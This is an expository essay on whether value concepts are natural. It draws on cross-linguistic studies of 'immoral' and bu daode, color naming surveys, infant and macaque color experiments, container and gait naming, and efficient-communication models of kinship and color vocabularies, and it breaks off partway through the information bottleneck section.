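# What Cross-Linguistic Variation in Categories Says About Whether Value Concepts Are Natural

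## What it would mean for a value concept to be natural

Value concepts are the concepts people use to judge conduct, character and outcomes, such as good, bad, cruel, fair and immoral. Linguists find some of them almost everywhere they look. In *Human Attribute Concepts*, Saucier, Thalmayer and Bel-Bahar (2014) searched the dictionaries of twelve languages that have had little or no contact with one another, from Maasai in East Africa to Inuktitut in the Arctic, and found words for "good" and "bad" in all of them. But people apply "immoral" differently from its usual Mandarin translation, *bu daode*. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, 2018) quotes figures from *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015), in which 70 percent of Beijing participants applied *bu daode* to spitting in the street and only 42 percent applied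 it to killing a person. Among Westerners, 11 percent called spitting in the street immoral and 81 percent called killing a person immoral.

Semantic typology is the comparative study of how languages divide a domain of meaning into words. A category is convergent if it develops independently in unrelated languages, and conventional if its boundaries depend on a community's history and could as easily have fallen elsewhere. "Natural" has several senses, and convergence is good evidence that a category is natural in only some of them.

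### Four senses of "natural"

A division may be natural for any learner, meaning that almost anything that had to predict events would draw it, whatever its senses and purposes. The line between liquid and solid is a plausible example. In AI alignment research, the natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many human concepts are natural in this way. If a value concept were, every community familiar with the relevant conduct would have it, with roughly the same boundaries, and so would a non-human observer who had watched enough of that conduct.

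A division may instead be natural for humans, because human perception, emotion or social life fixes where it falls. Saucier and colleagues consider two kinds of cause for value words. One is biological. If human brains sort stimuli into things to approach and things to avoid, every population will have a use for "good" and "bad". The other is social. Any society has standards that its members can fall short of, and people can disobey wherever there are ranks and gossip wherever they talk about their neighbors. All twelve languages have a word for "ashamed", although psychologists often regard shame as socially constructed. Either cause would lead unrelated peoples to develop similar value words, but the two have different implications for nonhuman creatures. A being that lived in ranked groups but had no human emotions might well need a word for disobedience, while the biological account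 gives no reason to expect it to share the human "bad".

Other divisions belong to one of several efficient solutions to a problem that all speakers share, which is that a larger vocabulary is more precise but harder to learn. According to the efficient communication hypothesis, actual word systems balance simplicity and informativeness nearly as well as possible. English has one word, "brother", where Mandarin has separate words for an older and a younger brother, and neither system is obviously inefficient. If the hypothesis is right, a few systems should recur among unrelated languages, and most of the logically possible ones should never occur. Which system a community has will depend partly on communicative need, meaning how often its speakers have to refer to a given thing.

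Last, a division may be merely familiar. People who have drawn a line since childhood rarely notice that they could do without it. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who has spent decades looking for meanings that all languages share, thinks "fair" is a word of this kind. According to Australian Book Review's notice of her book on English, she regards fairness as an Anglo concept with no equivalent in most other languages. Merely familiar categories should follow history, so they should cluster in language families and regions, become less common with distance, and not reappear among peoples who had no contact with those who had them.

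These senses overlap. Humans would draw any line that every learner would draw, so "natural for any learner" and "natural for humans" both predict that unrelated languages will agree. Because agreement is about equally likely under either hypothesis, it barely shifts the odds between them. It does strongly favor either one over "merely familiar", provided the languages really are unrelated. All the world's languages have human speakers, so they amount to a single case on the question of other learners. The twelve dictionaries are therefore good evidence that "bad" is not a local habit, but almost no evidence that a learner without human needs would arrive at it.

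Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. If communities that see the same conduct draw the boundary in different places, then not every learner finds the same boundary, which counts directly against the strongest claim of naturalness.

If a non-human learner acquired a human category from human speech, its use of that category is little evidence that the category is natural. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) notes that people blind from birth can tell that red is nearer to orange than to green. They can have learned this only from what other people tell them. They have learned a division that sighted people made, which is no sign that they would have come to it unaided.

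A machine that learns values from text is in a similar position. It can pick up whatever distinctions its sources make, and it needs some way to tell the ones that people everywhere share from the habits of the communities that wrote most of the text. The tools for checking this may be biased toward the same communities. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), for example, studied how language models reason about moral questions in several languages, using a dictionary of moral words that existed only in English and had to be translated.

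### Four kinds of value concept

Whether value concepts are natural also depends on which ones are in question. Thin evaluative concepts, such as good, bad and ought, evaluate with little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an act bad commits the speaker to hardly anything about what the act was like. Convergence on thin terms is therefore easy to find but hard to interpret, since two peoples may both have a word for "bad" and agree about very few bad acts.

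Thick evaluative concepts, such as cruel, humble and honorable, both describe and evaluate. For example, an act is selfish only if the agent puts herself ahead of others to some degree. Because of this descriptive content, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls them especially good candidates for evaluative concepts that pick out properties in the world, so a search for a value concept that is natural for any learner might start with them. But the descriptive content is often specific to a culture. "Chaste" has a role in one kind of sexual morality and "noble" in a certain kind of honor culture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it.

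An argument by the philosopher John McDowell implies that an outsider could not predict which new acts a community would call lewd without understanding the word's evaluative point. If he is right, no amount of non-evaluative description would lead a learner to the category. The learner might still succeed by modeling the insiders' attitudes, but then it would be learning about people, and the category would be natural for humans at most. If some non-evaluative rule does capture the insiders' usage, McDowell is wrong, and the category could still be natural in the stronger sense.

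The moral domain is the set of norms that people class as moral rather than as etiquette, law, religion or prudence. A community can condemn many acts without sorting its condemnations in this way. Dranseika and colleagues point out that the early Chinese term *li*, usually translated "ritual", covers ceremony, custom, etiquette and morals, which makes a strict line between moral and conventional norms hard to expect in that tradition. Wierzbicka argued in "Moral sense" (2007), which the website NSM Approach summarizes, that the English phrase "moral sense" has no counterpart even in Spanish or German, and that English lacked it until the philosophers known as the British moralists invented it. Condemnation could therefore be universal even if only some communities separate moral norms from other kinds.

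People may also have the same value words but rank the values differently. Moral foundations theory, an influential account in psychology, posits universal intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) summarizes the theory as holding that experience and social setting lead people to prioritize these intuitions differently, and that religious people and political conservatives tend to give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Even if every language had a word for loyalty, we would not know from that how often speakers put loyalty to a friend above fairness to a stranger.

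### Languages as partly independent tests

Over many generations, the speakers of a language settle which distinctions deserve a word. When two peoples without contact arrive at the same category, it is like repeating an experiment and getting the same result. How much such agreement proves depends on the number of languages compared. Suppose that a share *p* of all languages has a word for "bad". The chance that twelve languages drawn at random all have one is *p*¹². If *p* is 0.95, that chance is 0.54, so all twelve will more likely than not have the word even though one language in twenty lacks it. The chance drops below the usual 5 percent threshold only if *p* is below about 0.78. Finding the word in all twelve languages therefore shows that it is very common, but not that it is universal.

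The calculation also assumes that the languages are independent. If shared history made the twelve languages equivalent to only three independent cases, finding the word in all twelve would be compatible with only 37 percent of languages having it. This dependence, known as Galton's problem, comes from common ancestry and borrowing. In *From Text to Thought*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021) give the example of Italy and Spain, which studies often count as two cases although 80 percent of their vocabularies overlap. They also describe a much-cited correlation between a society's level of infectious disease and its political conservatism, which loses statistical significance once researchers control for language family and region. Languages also borrow value words, as English did when it took "honesty" from French.

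*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they appear in, and found that English, Polish and French largely share the contrast between positive and negative. All three are Indo-European languages whose speakers have been in contact for centuries, so the finding adds little support to the claim that all humans share this contrast.

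Choosing languages from different families removes only part of the dependence between them. *Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture* (Holman, Wichmann and colleagues, 2015) found that similarity falls with geographic distance even among languages and cultures with no known common ancestor, which suggests that neighbors copy one another. Ancestry also affects meaning. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compared the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and found that less closely related languages differed more in every domain examined, including the one containing evaluative words. It measured relatedness by how alike the languages' basic words sound, so the measure may partly reflect borrowing.

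*Solving Galton's problem* lists several workable remedies. Phylogenetic analysis places languages on a family tree, so that researchers can estimate how often a category arose instead of counting how many languages now have it. Sister pair comparison matches closely related languages, because each pair has had its own history since the two languages split. Saucier and colleagues did something simpler and picked twelve languages from twelve families on several continents, so their small sample deserves more weight than a larger one drawn from Europe would.

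A second threat is translation through English. Saucier and colleagues counted a concept as present when the same English root appeared among a dictionary's translations, and by that test eleven of the twelve languages have "right" and eleven have "wrong". Wierzbicka, using a different method, holds that good and bad are universal but right and wrong are not. A lexicographer writing for English readers may well put "wrong" beside a word that means something nearer to "mistaken" or "crooked", and Saucier and colleagues accept that a translator's preferences can affect the glosses. Their count therefore shows that "wrong" was a serviceable translation in eleven languages, but not that speakers of those languages distinguish a wrong act from a bad one as English speakers do.

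Asking bilingual speakers does not remove the difficulty. When Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and the last wrote a variant of it. Another 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all picked *bu daode*. Despite this agreement on the translation, the acts people describe with the two words differ. Dranseika and colleagues see a wider bias in such comparisons, because scholars take the English term as the reference point and almost never start from the Chinese one.

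The third threat is the gap between having a word and having a concept. People use concepts to sort and reason, and they can have a concept without a word for it, or a word without the concept. English speakers easily understand *Schadenfreude*, pleasure at another's misfortune, although English has no native word for it. Saucier and colleagues conclude that a missing word "says more about habit than about ability". Wierzbicka draws a stronger conclusion from such gaps. Many languages have no word for "color", and in a 2008 paper listed by NSM Approach she argued that their speakers, who see colors perfectly well, cannot ask what color a thing is and presumably never wonder. Vocabulary alone cannot settle this disagreement. We would also need evidence about how those speakers sort, remember or compare things when they aren't asked to name them.

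The opposite error is to infer a shared concept from a shared word. Languages often colexify meanings, using one word for two things that other languages name separately. English "good" covers both moral goodness and competence. A word translated as "good" in a Hopi or Fijian dictionary might be used to praise a person's character, their skill at some task, or both, and only examples of the word in use can show which.

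## Naming experiments with colors, containers and movements

A dictionary shows how a lexicographer translates a word, but not the full range of things to which speakers apply it. Naming experiments collect that information directly by showing the same objects, pictures or films to speakers of several languages and recording what each person calls each item. The experimenter can then treat a word's use as a set of items and compare it with the set for any word in another language, without translating either word. Since everyone names the same items, differences in naming cannot come from differences in the items shown.

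Researchers have applied the method most extensively to color, testing infants and monkeys as well as speakers of more than a hundred languages.

### Color terms in 20 languages, then 110

Anthropologists in the 1950s generally taught that each language divides the spectrum arbitrarily. Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language* recounts that Paul Kay went to Tahiti as a graduate student in 1959 expecting to struggle with the local color words, but most of them matched categories he already knew. One exception was *ninamu*, which covers both green and blue. Another anthropologist, Brent Berlin, had found the same categories, including a single word for green and blue, among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico.

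Berlin and Kay tested speakers of 20 languages with 329 color chips, and took the color vocabularies of another 78 languages from earlier work. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969) they argued that all languages draw their basic color terms, the simplest and broadest, from the same 11 categories: white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. They also saw a rough order in which vocabularies grow. Languages with only two terms divide colors into blacks and whites. The third term is for red, the fourth is for green or yellow, and later terms are for blue and then brown.

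This was a broad conclusion to draw from limited evidence. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, acknowledge that 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, so the agreement might have spread with industrialization. For most languages, Berlin and Kay tested only one speaker. They did the testing in the San Francisco Bay Area, and every speaker also knew English. They also judged by eye whether the categories of different languages clustered together, and people sometimes see clusters in randomly scattered points.

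The World Color Survey was meant to correct these faults. In the late 1970s, fieldworkers from the Summer Institute of Linguistics, many of them missionaries, took 330 color chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, nonindustrial societies. They interviewed an average of 24 people per language, choosing monolingual speakers where possible. Of the chips, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation (vividness) available, and the other ten ranged from black through gray to white. The fieldworkers showed the chips one at a time in a fixed random order and, according to the John Templeton Foundation, asked the nearest local equivalent of "What color is this?" Speakers also picked the best example or examples of each of their basic color terms.

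Kay and Regier used these data for the first objective test of whether color categories cluster across languages. They began by reducing each term to a point. For each speaker, they averaged the positions of all the chips the speaker had called by that term, then averaged across speakers and moved the result to the most similar chip in the set. For this they needed a color space in which distances correspond to how different two colors look. The Munsell system, which defines the chips, lacks such distances, so they converted the chips to CIELAB, a standard color space that has them.

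Next they measured how scattered the points were. For every term in every language, they found the nearest term in each of the other languages and added up the distances:

*D* = Σ(*l*, *m*) Σ(*c* in *l*) min(*k* in *m*) distance(*c*, *k*)

Here *l* and *m* are languages, and *c* and *k* are terms in them. If two languages have terms centered on the same chip, those terms add nothing to *D*, so a low *D* means the categories cluster.

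A low *D* proves little by itself, because the terms of any language tend to spread across the color space, and some will fall near those of other languages by chance. Kay and Regier therefore created 1,000 artificial data sets by rotating all of each language's terms together around the hue circle, using a different random angle for each language. This preserved the spacing of terms within each language but removed any agreement between languages beyond chance. The real data had a lower *D* than any of the 1,000 artificial sets (P < 0.001).

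They compared the 110 languages with Berlin and Kay's original 20 in a similar test, and the real terms were again closer together than those in any artificial set. The result held when they dropped the three unwritten languages among the 20, so industrialization cannot explain the agreement. They also counted how many individual speakers' category centers fell on each chip. The average was 153 for the 11 chips at the centers of the English terms and 61 for the other chips.

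The random rotation treats every language as independent, but the sample includes two dialects of Tarahumara and several Mayan languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the probability suggests. Still, the languages come from West Africa, the Amazon, New Guinea, Australia and the Arctic, among other places, so common ancestry or borrowing seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The test concerns only a statistical tendency in the centers of categories. Kay and Regier accept that languages differ considerably in their number of major color terms and can differ significantly in where the boundaries fall. Most of the languages in the survey have one term for green and blue, and its center lies between those of English "green" and "blue".

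### Objections to the color evidence

Some critics think the question itself produced part of the agreement. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, speakers had to give every chip a "basic colour term", which presupposes that their language has a set of such terms that covers all colors. Levinson's *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* offers a language of Papua New Guinea as a counterexample to the claim that all languages treat color as a single domain and name the whole of it. Wierzbicka points out that languages often have no word for "color", and in those languages a fieldworker cannot ask the question directly.

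A related worry is that some color words may be only partly about color. Some researchers have interpreted color terms in Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, and in Zuni, a Native American language, as expressing qualities such as dryness and freshness. The chips differ in hue, lightness and saturation, but not in dryness or freshness. If a word means something like "fresh and green", the survey will record only the "green" part. A naming experiment can detect only the parts of a word's meaning that vary among the items it uses.

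Kay and Regier's statistics limit these difficulties but do not remove them. Having to name every chip might make speakers extend their words to colors they would normally leave unnamed, but it would not obviously make speakers in Ghana and Peru center their categories on the same colors. The survey is therefore better evidence about where color categories tend to fall than about whether every language has a full set of them.

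Another problem is that the chips differed in saturation. Each chip was as vivid as possible for its hue and lightness, but some hues can be made more vivid than others, so certain chips may have stood out for that reason alone. Some evidence on this comes from a dispute about the color words of the Hadza, a people of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The vision scientist Christoph Witzel criticized a study of these words, partly because speakers might have agreed more about colors that the researchers had not included. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the researchers' reply, reports that few groups of tiles to which speakers gave the same name crossed a boundary between the proposed universal categories. Most groups covered a narrow range of hues but a wide range of saturations, and only 6 percent contained tiles of a single saturation. Hadza speakers were evidently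 naming hue much more than vividness, which makes it less likely that vividness created the categories, although it could still have influenced which chips people in the larger survey chose as best examples.

Languages that fit the pattern badly are the most direct challenge to it. Karajá, spoken in Brazil, has one term for yellow, green and blue. Korean separates yellow-green (*yeondu*) from green (*chorok*), a boundary that Nautilus reports in no other language. Berinmo, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has boundaries that differ from the English ones. In memory tests, Berinmo speakers distinguish colors better when the colors lie on opposite sides of a Berinmo boundary, but an English boundary gives them no advantage, while English speakers benefit only from the English boundaries.

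Kay and Regier argue that the boundaries of color categories vary while their centers are anchored at certain privileged points. But Jameson (2005), in *Culture and Cognition*, doubts that people share even those points. When asked to pick a red, yellow, green or blue with no trace of any other hue, people with normal color vision may differ by up to four of the 40 Munsell hue steps, a tenth of the hue circle. In another comparison, observers in India and the United States divided colors into similar categories but chose systematically different best examples.

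Jameson also points to color-blind people, who may be unable to tell a particular red from a particular blue-green and yet name both much as their neighbors do. Members of a community can therefore agree on names without having the same experience. Peoples who never met had no common usage to copy, so agreement between them needs a further explanation. Jameson suggests that their color vocabularies converged because they developed under similar cognitive and social pressures, and mathematical models of word systems have since made proposals of this kind more precise. If Jameson is right, color categories are convergent, but human eyes do not directly determine them.

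### Infants and monkeys

If color categories come from learning color words, infants should not have them. Skelton and colleagues tested this with babies of four to six months. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalyzes their data, describes how the researchers showed each baby one hue repeatedly until it became familiar, and then a new one. They used 13 pairs of hues with separate groups of babies. Infants tend to look longer at things that seem new to them. If they look longer when the hue changes from lime green to sea blue than when it changes from lime green to forest green, they are probably treating the two greens as the same kind of thing. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that the study found evidence of infant categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple, but not pink.

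Brain measurements give a similar result for one of these boundaries. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (2016), Kuriki, Yang and colleagues showed infants aged five to seven months a display that alternated either between green and blue or between two greens. The colors in both pairs differed by the same amount. Only the alternation between green and blue increased oxygen-rich blood around the occipito-temporal cortex, a region toward the back and side of the brain. Adults also responded more strongly to the green–blue alternation.

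So infants seem to have some color categories before they could have learned the words for them, but this does not show that the categories are innate. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue that the many toys, clothes and faces a baby has seen by four months could have shaped the infants' responses. They instead studied macaques, which have no language but have nearly the same cones in their eyes as humans and similar thresholds for detecting color.

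In their experiment, four monkeys saw a colored disc, waited up to 900 milliseconds after it disappeared, and then chose among four discs. They earned a reward only for choosing the one that matched exactly. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials with 64 hues. Their errors were the informative trials, because a category should pull mistakes toward its center. A monkey with a category for blue would tend to remember a slightly greenish blue as bluer than it was.

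The monkeys at first appeared to share two categories, one around peach and one around teal, but uneven spacing in the standard color space explained their shared errors better. If the hues in those regions are harder to tell apart than the color space implies, mistakes will pile up there even without a category. A true category should lead a monkey to mistake a color far from the center for one nearer to it more often than the reverse, whereas uneven spacing should make the two mistakes about equally common. When Garside and colleagues reanalyzed data from human subjects, a model with true categories fitted better, although uneven spacing played a part there too.

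One monkey did have a category of its own, for pea green. This matters for interpreting the negative result because it shows that the method can detect a category in a monkey and that a monkey can form one without language. Unlike humans, however, the monkeys did not form the same categories as each other.

The comparison is limited because most of the human data came from a version of the task in which people chose from a continuous ring of colors and received no reward for accuracy. It also revealed only four or five categories, at roughly pink, orange, green and blue, partly because hues of equal brightness and saturation include no good red or yellow. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* notes that these categories do not match those of the World Color Survey. It also describes older experiments in which pigeons, trained to match colors to one of three samples, switched from one sample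 to another at consistent hues. The boundaries at those hues may be real, but consistent switching in a trained task is weaker evidence than a bias in errors that the training did not reward.

If both the infant and macaque results are right, color categories need neither color words nor innate perceptual boundaries, and something else that human infants have and macaques lack must help produce them. This could be a difference in the brain or experience with objects whose colors matter. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, tested the second idea by training two monkeys over nine years to associate 12 shapes with particular colors. In a matching task much like the earlier one, each trained monkey showed four to six biases, while untrained animals showed two. However, the two trained monkeys' biases fell in somewhat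 different places even though both had learned the same objects. The researchers also could not firmly distinguish true categories from uneven spacing.

The macaque results count against the claim that color categories are natural for any learner. Surveys of human languages cannot provide this evidence because they cover only our species. Macaques have nearly the same eyes as humans, but they do not arrive at our color categories on their own. Although four monkeys are a small sample, the result is a reason for caution about value concepts, where the differences between humans and other possible learners may be much larger than a difference in color experience.

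### Bottles, jars and botellas

Speakers of different languages divide colors differently, which is perhaps unsurprising, since colors shade into one another. They also divide household objects differently, even though a bottle and a jar differ in shape and use.

In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues published an experiment in which speakers of English, Mandarin and Spanish named 60 common containers and sorted them by similarity. According to *Where are the Concepts?*, by Malt, Gennari and colleagues, the three groups named the containers in distinctly different ways, but their judgements of similarity corresponded strongly. Not all languages distinguish bottles from jars as English does, and even *bottle* and the similar-looking Spanish *botella* apply to somewhat different sets of objects.

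Speakers of the three languages seem to notice much the same resemblances among containers but group them under words in different ways. The researchers might have concluded from the names alone that the three groups thought about containers differently, or expected the vocabularies to match if they had collected only similarity judgements. Each language's grouping may still be an efficient way to talk about containers, whether or not other languages share it.

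Other studies found the same contrast. French and Dutch speakers in Belgium, who presumably use many of the same products, differed more in what they called containers than in which ones they judged alike. A study of 17 languages by Roberson and colleagues found considerable similarity in how people sorted colors, despite substantial differences in how they named them. Korean and English speakers differed less in how they remembered an object's location than in how they described it.

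The container experiment shows that people can differ greatly in their names for things while agreeing about how the things resemble one another, so naming alone is a poor guide to concepts. It does not prove that words have no effect on thought, and the Berinmo memory results show that names can matter even in tasks where nobody has to speak. Sorting may also reveal very little about concepts. People may put two tall glass vessels with narrow necks in one pile because they look alike, without using whatever concept they would apply when shopping or cooking. Agreement in sorting could then reflect shared eyesight more than shared thought.

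### Walking and running

Speakers of different languages seem especially likely to share concepts of how people move, because human bodies work the same way everywhere. Malt and colleagues filmed an American student moving in 36 ways, including walking, running, hopping and marching. They asked speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese to complete the equivalent of "What is the woman doing? She is …".

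English and Dutch speakers used more distinct verbs than Spanish and Japanese speakers did. English speakers distinguish hopping from jumping, while Spanish speakers often used *saltar* for both and added that the woman in the clip was on one foot or two. These additions show that Spanish speakers noticed the difference, though they had no separate verb for it. For some clips, fewer than 30 percent of the speakers of a language agreed on any one name.

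For each of the 630 possible pairs of clips, Malt and colleagues counted how many speakers of a language had given both clips the same name. They treated clips that often shared a name as similar, even if some speakers distinguished them. Correlations between the resulting similarity tables, one for each language, ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. The languages thus had a good deal in common that a comparison of their most frequent verbs would miss.

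The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of similarities into a map where similar items lie close together. When they combined all four languages, the map separated walking, where the body swings over the legs like a pendulum and one foot is always on the ground, from running, hopping and jumping, where the body hits the ground and bounces off. The only clip on the wrong side was a trot in which the woman bounced but hardly ever had both feet in the air. A second dimension ran roughly from slow, cautious movements to fast, aggressive ones.

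This break between pendulum and bouncing movements was less tidy in the individual languages. In the Dutch and Japanese data, it divided nearly all the clips into two main groups. In English, running clustered with the walking movements, and in Spanish, walking backwards and some kinds of marching clustered with the bouncing ones. The smaller groups on the combined map did not neatly match the verbs of any of the four languages. An investigator who knew only English could not have told which of its distinctions speakers of other languages shared.

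Related studies support the main finding. *Human locomotion in languages* also analyzed names for 36 movements in these four languages. It found that the common patterns mostly followed physical similarity, and that every obvious physical distinction was reflected in the names of at least one language. In *Manners of human gait*, Slobin, Ibarretxe-Antuñano and colleagues filmed people moving in natural circumstances and found that descriptions of the movements in English, Polish, French, Spanish and Basque formed four main clusters, including walking and running.

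The evidence is narrower than that for color. It covers only four languages, two of which (English and Dutch) are closely related, and most of the participants were students. The map also comes from names alone, so the shared way of thinking that Malt and colleagues infer from it still needs a separate similarity test like the one they ran for containers. But the main division, between swinging and bouncing, has a clear physical basis. A machine that had to predict how legged animals move would have a reason to separate the two even if it knew no human language, so this division is more plausibly natural for any learner than "blue" is.

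These experiments suggest two readings of the disagreement over "immoral" and *bu daode*. Beijing and Western participants may see spitting and killing differently, or they may agree about how the acts compare but apply their words to different parts of a shared range. We cannot tell which reading is right only from lists of the acts each word applies to. We would also need to know which acts each group judges to be alike, and in what respects. Agreement about similarity would not make the words equivalent, just as it does not make *botella* mean "bottle", but it would show that the words divide a shared range.

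### Why there is no color chart for "unjust"

A value-word version of the color survey could ask speakers of 110 languages which of 330 acts are unjust. This would be useful, but the acts would be hard to arrange in a chart. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* attributes the success of color research partly to color being physical and quantifiable. Hue, lightness and saturation fix a chip's place in the grid, and Kay and Regier could test for clustering only because they had a measure of the distance between any two chips. Nobody has a comparable measure of the distance between acts such as breaking a promise and underpaying a worker.

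It is also unclear which features of an act the chart should vary. Harm, intention, consent, rank, kinship and past favors are all candidates, and choosing among them means taking a view about what injustice is. If speakers of some language thought it unjust to charge a cousin full price, a chart that left out kinship would miss that part of their word's meaning, just as color chips miss freshness.

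Besides, much of what makes an act unjust is invisible. A film of a woman taking a bag from a man might show a theft or an owner recovering her property. Viewers have to fill in the background, and people from different communities may fill it in differently. They would then be judging different acts, and the method would lose its main advantage.

Standard vignettes, the short descriptions of conduct already common in research on moral judgement, are a partial substitute. The experimenter can state who owned a bag, for example, and then change one fact at a time. But a vignette has to be translated, and words such as "owner", "promise" and "steal" may not mean quite the same thing everywhere. Filmed acts avoid most of the translation but leave more for viewers to guess. A film with a few plain sentences of background would be a reasonable compromise.

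The locomotion study shows that researchers could analyze such material without a ready-made chart. They could count how often speakers of each language apply the same value word to each pair of acts, then compare the counts across languages. They could also ask people to sort the acts by similarity, as in the container experiment. If speakers of different languages grouped the acts differently by word but sorted them similarly, the boundaries of the value words would look conventional, while the underlying similarities would look shared. If the sorting differed too, the disagreement would extend beyond vocabulary. Either result would hold only for the acts tested, so researchers from several communities would need to choose them together.

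## Mathematical models of efficient word systems

Languages name colors and containers differently, yet unrelated languages often center their color terms on the same colors. The efficient communication hypothesis could explain both the variety and its limits. Researchers have expressed it mathematically to score the efficiency of a language's words and compare them with hypothetical vocabularies.

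### A speaker, a word and a listener's guess

The version of the model that Xu, Regier and Malt (2015) use in *Semantic chaining and efficient communication* has one speaker and one listener. The speaker has a particular thing in mind, *i*, and says a word that covers it. The listener knows what the word covers but not which of those things the speaker means, so she spreads her belief over them. If *L*(*i*) is the probability she gives to the right one, the information lost, in bits, is:

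*C*(*i*) = log₂(1/*L*(*i*))

A listener who is certain and right loses nothing. If she has two equally likely candidates she loses 1 bit, which is what the answer to one yes-or-no question would supply, and with four candidates she loses 2. The loss for a whole vocabulary is the average over everything people talk about:

*E*[*C*] = Σ *N*(*i*) *C*(*i*)

*N*(*i*) is the communicative need for *i*, the share of all references that are to that thing.

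A language with a separate word for everything would lose no information, but nobody could learn it. The model therefore needs a measure of complexity as well. Some researchers count words, and others add up the lengths of the words' shortest definitions.

Suppose people talk equally often about four kinds of sibling: older brothers, younger brothers, older sisters and younger sisters. Let complexity be the number of features (male, female, older or younger) in the shortest definitions of all the words, not counting "sibling" itself.

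| Words in the system | Features in the definitions | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all siblings | 0 | 2 |
| "Brother" and "sister" | 2 | 1 |
| "Older sibling" and "younger sibling" | 2 | 1 |
| "Older brother", "younger brother" and "sister" | 5 | 0.5 |
| Four separate words | 8 | 0 |
| One word for older brothers and younger sisters, another for younger brothers and older sisters | 8 | 1 |

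The system in the bottom row loses 1 bit, as English does, but it is much more complex because its words have long definitions, such as "male and older, or female and younger". Mandarin, which has four separate words, is no more complex than this system and loses nothing. English and Mandarin therefore both dominate it, meaning that they are at least as good in both precision and simplicity and better in one. Systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, and the other five in the table are all on it. English ties exactly with a language that has only "older sibling" and "younger sibling", so the model ranks neither above the other.

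These results depend on which features count as basic. If human minds had a single feature for "older brother or younger sister", a word for that group would be as simple as "brother". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) that modelers have to specify the basic features for each domain, and that one way to justify the choice is to infer the features from how people learn new concepts. Sex and relative age are reasonable choices for siblings, but there is no equally obvious list of features for conduct.

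The model also assumes that speakers must use a single word, but English speakers who want to be precise can say "my older brother", which loses no information and takes slightly longer. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest that languages should have single words for distinctions their speakers often need and use phrases for the rest.

### Kinship terms in 487 languages

Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, applied this kind of reasoning to whole kinship systems. According to Science News' *Family labels framed similarly across cultures*, they used complete sets of kin terms from 487 languages, which represent a tiny portion of the possible ways to classify relatives. They defined the terms using basic features such as "parent" and "female", and measured a system's complexity by the smallest number of rules that would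 generate all its terms. They concluded that actual systems achieve a near-optimal trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. Few languages, then, could become much more precise without becoming more complex.

The sample is impressively large, although Galton's problem reduces its weight. Kemp and Regier also assumed that speakers of all languages have the same needs. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, instead estimated needs separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases such as "my mother" in collections of text. They divided the count for an ambiguous word, such as "brother", equally among the relatives it could mean.

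Le and colleagues replaced the length of definitions with a measure of the information that words carry, and proved that the loss is then:

*Loss* = *H* − *C* + *D*

*H* is the listener's uncertainty before she hears a word, and *C* is the information that words carry about which relative the speaker means. *D* is the average penalty when listeners interpret words differently from how speakers use them. Because *D* cannot be negative, the smallest possible loss is *H* − *C*.

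This result implies that if listeners know exactly how speakers use each word, *D* is zero and every naming system is optimal, however strange its categories. In the sibling example, *H* is 2 bits. English has a *C* of 1 bit and loses 1 bit, as does the system that groups older brothers with younger sisters. The formula measures misunderstanding but doesn't explain why a language would avoid such a grouping. To explain that, Kemp and Regier need their further assumption that people find some definitions simpler than others.

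### The information bottleneck and color

Colors do not have short definitions made of features, so research on color usually measures complexity in terms of information. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used the information bottleneck, a mathematical account of the best trade-off between compressing meanings into words and keeping information about them. The best vocabulary is the one that minimizes:

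*F* = *I*(*M*;*W*) − *β* *I*(*W*;*U*)

*M* is the meaning in the speaker's mind, *W* is the word, and *U* is the color that the listener is trying to recover. Because people cannot perceive or remember colors perfectly, the model represents each meaning as a spread of probability over similar colors. The first term is complexity:

*I*(*M*;*W*) = Σ *p*(*m*) *q*(*w*|*m*) log₂[*q*(*w*|*m*)/*q*(*w*)]

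Here *p*(*m*) is how often speakers need to express meaning *m*, *q*(*w*|*m*) is the probability that a speaker uses word *w* for it, and *q*(*w*) is the word's overall frequency. The sum runs over all meanings and words. It is zero if speakers use one word for everything, and it rises as they draw more distinctions. *I*(*W*;*U*) is accuracy, or how much information a word gives the listener about the color.

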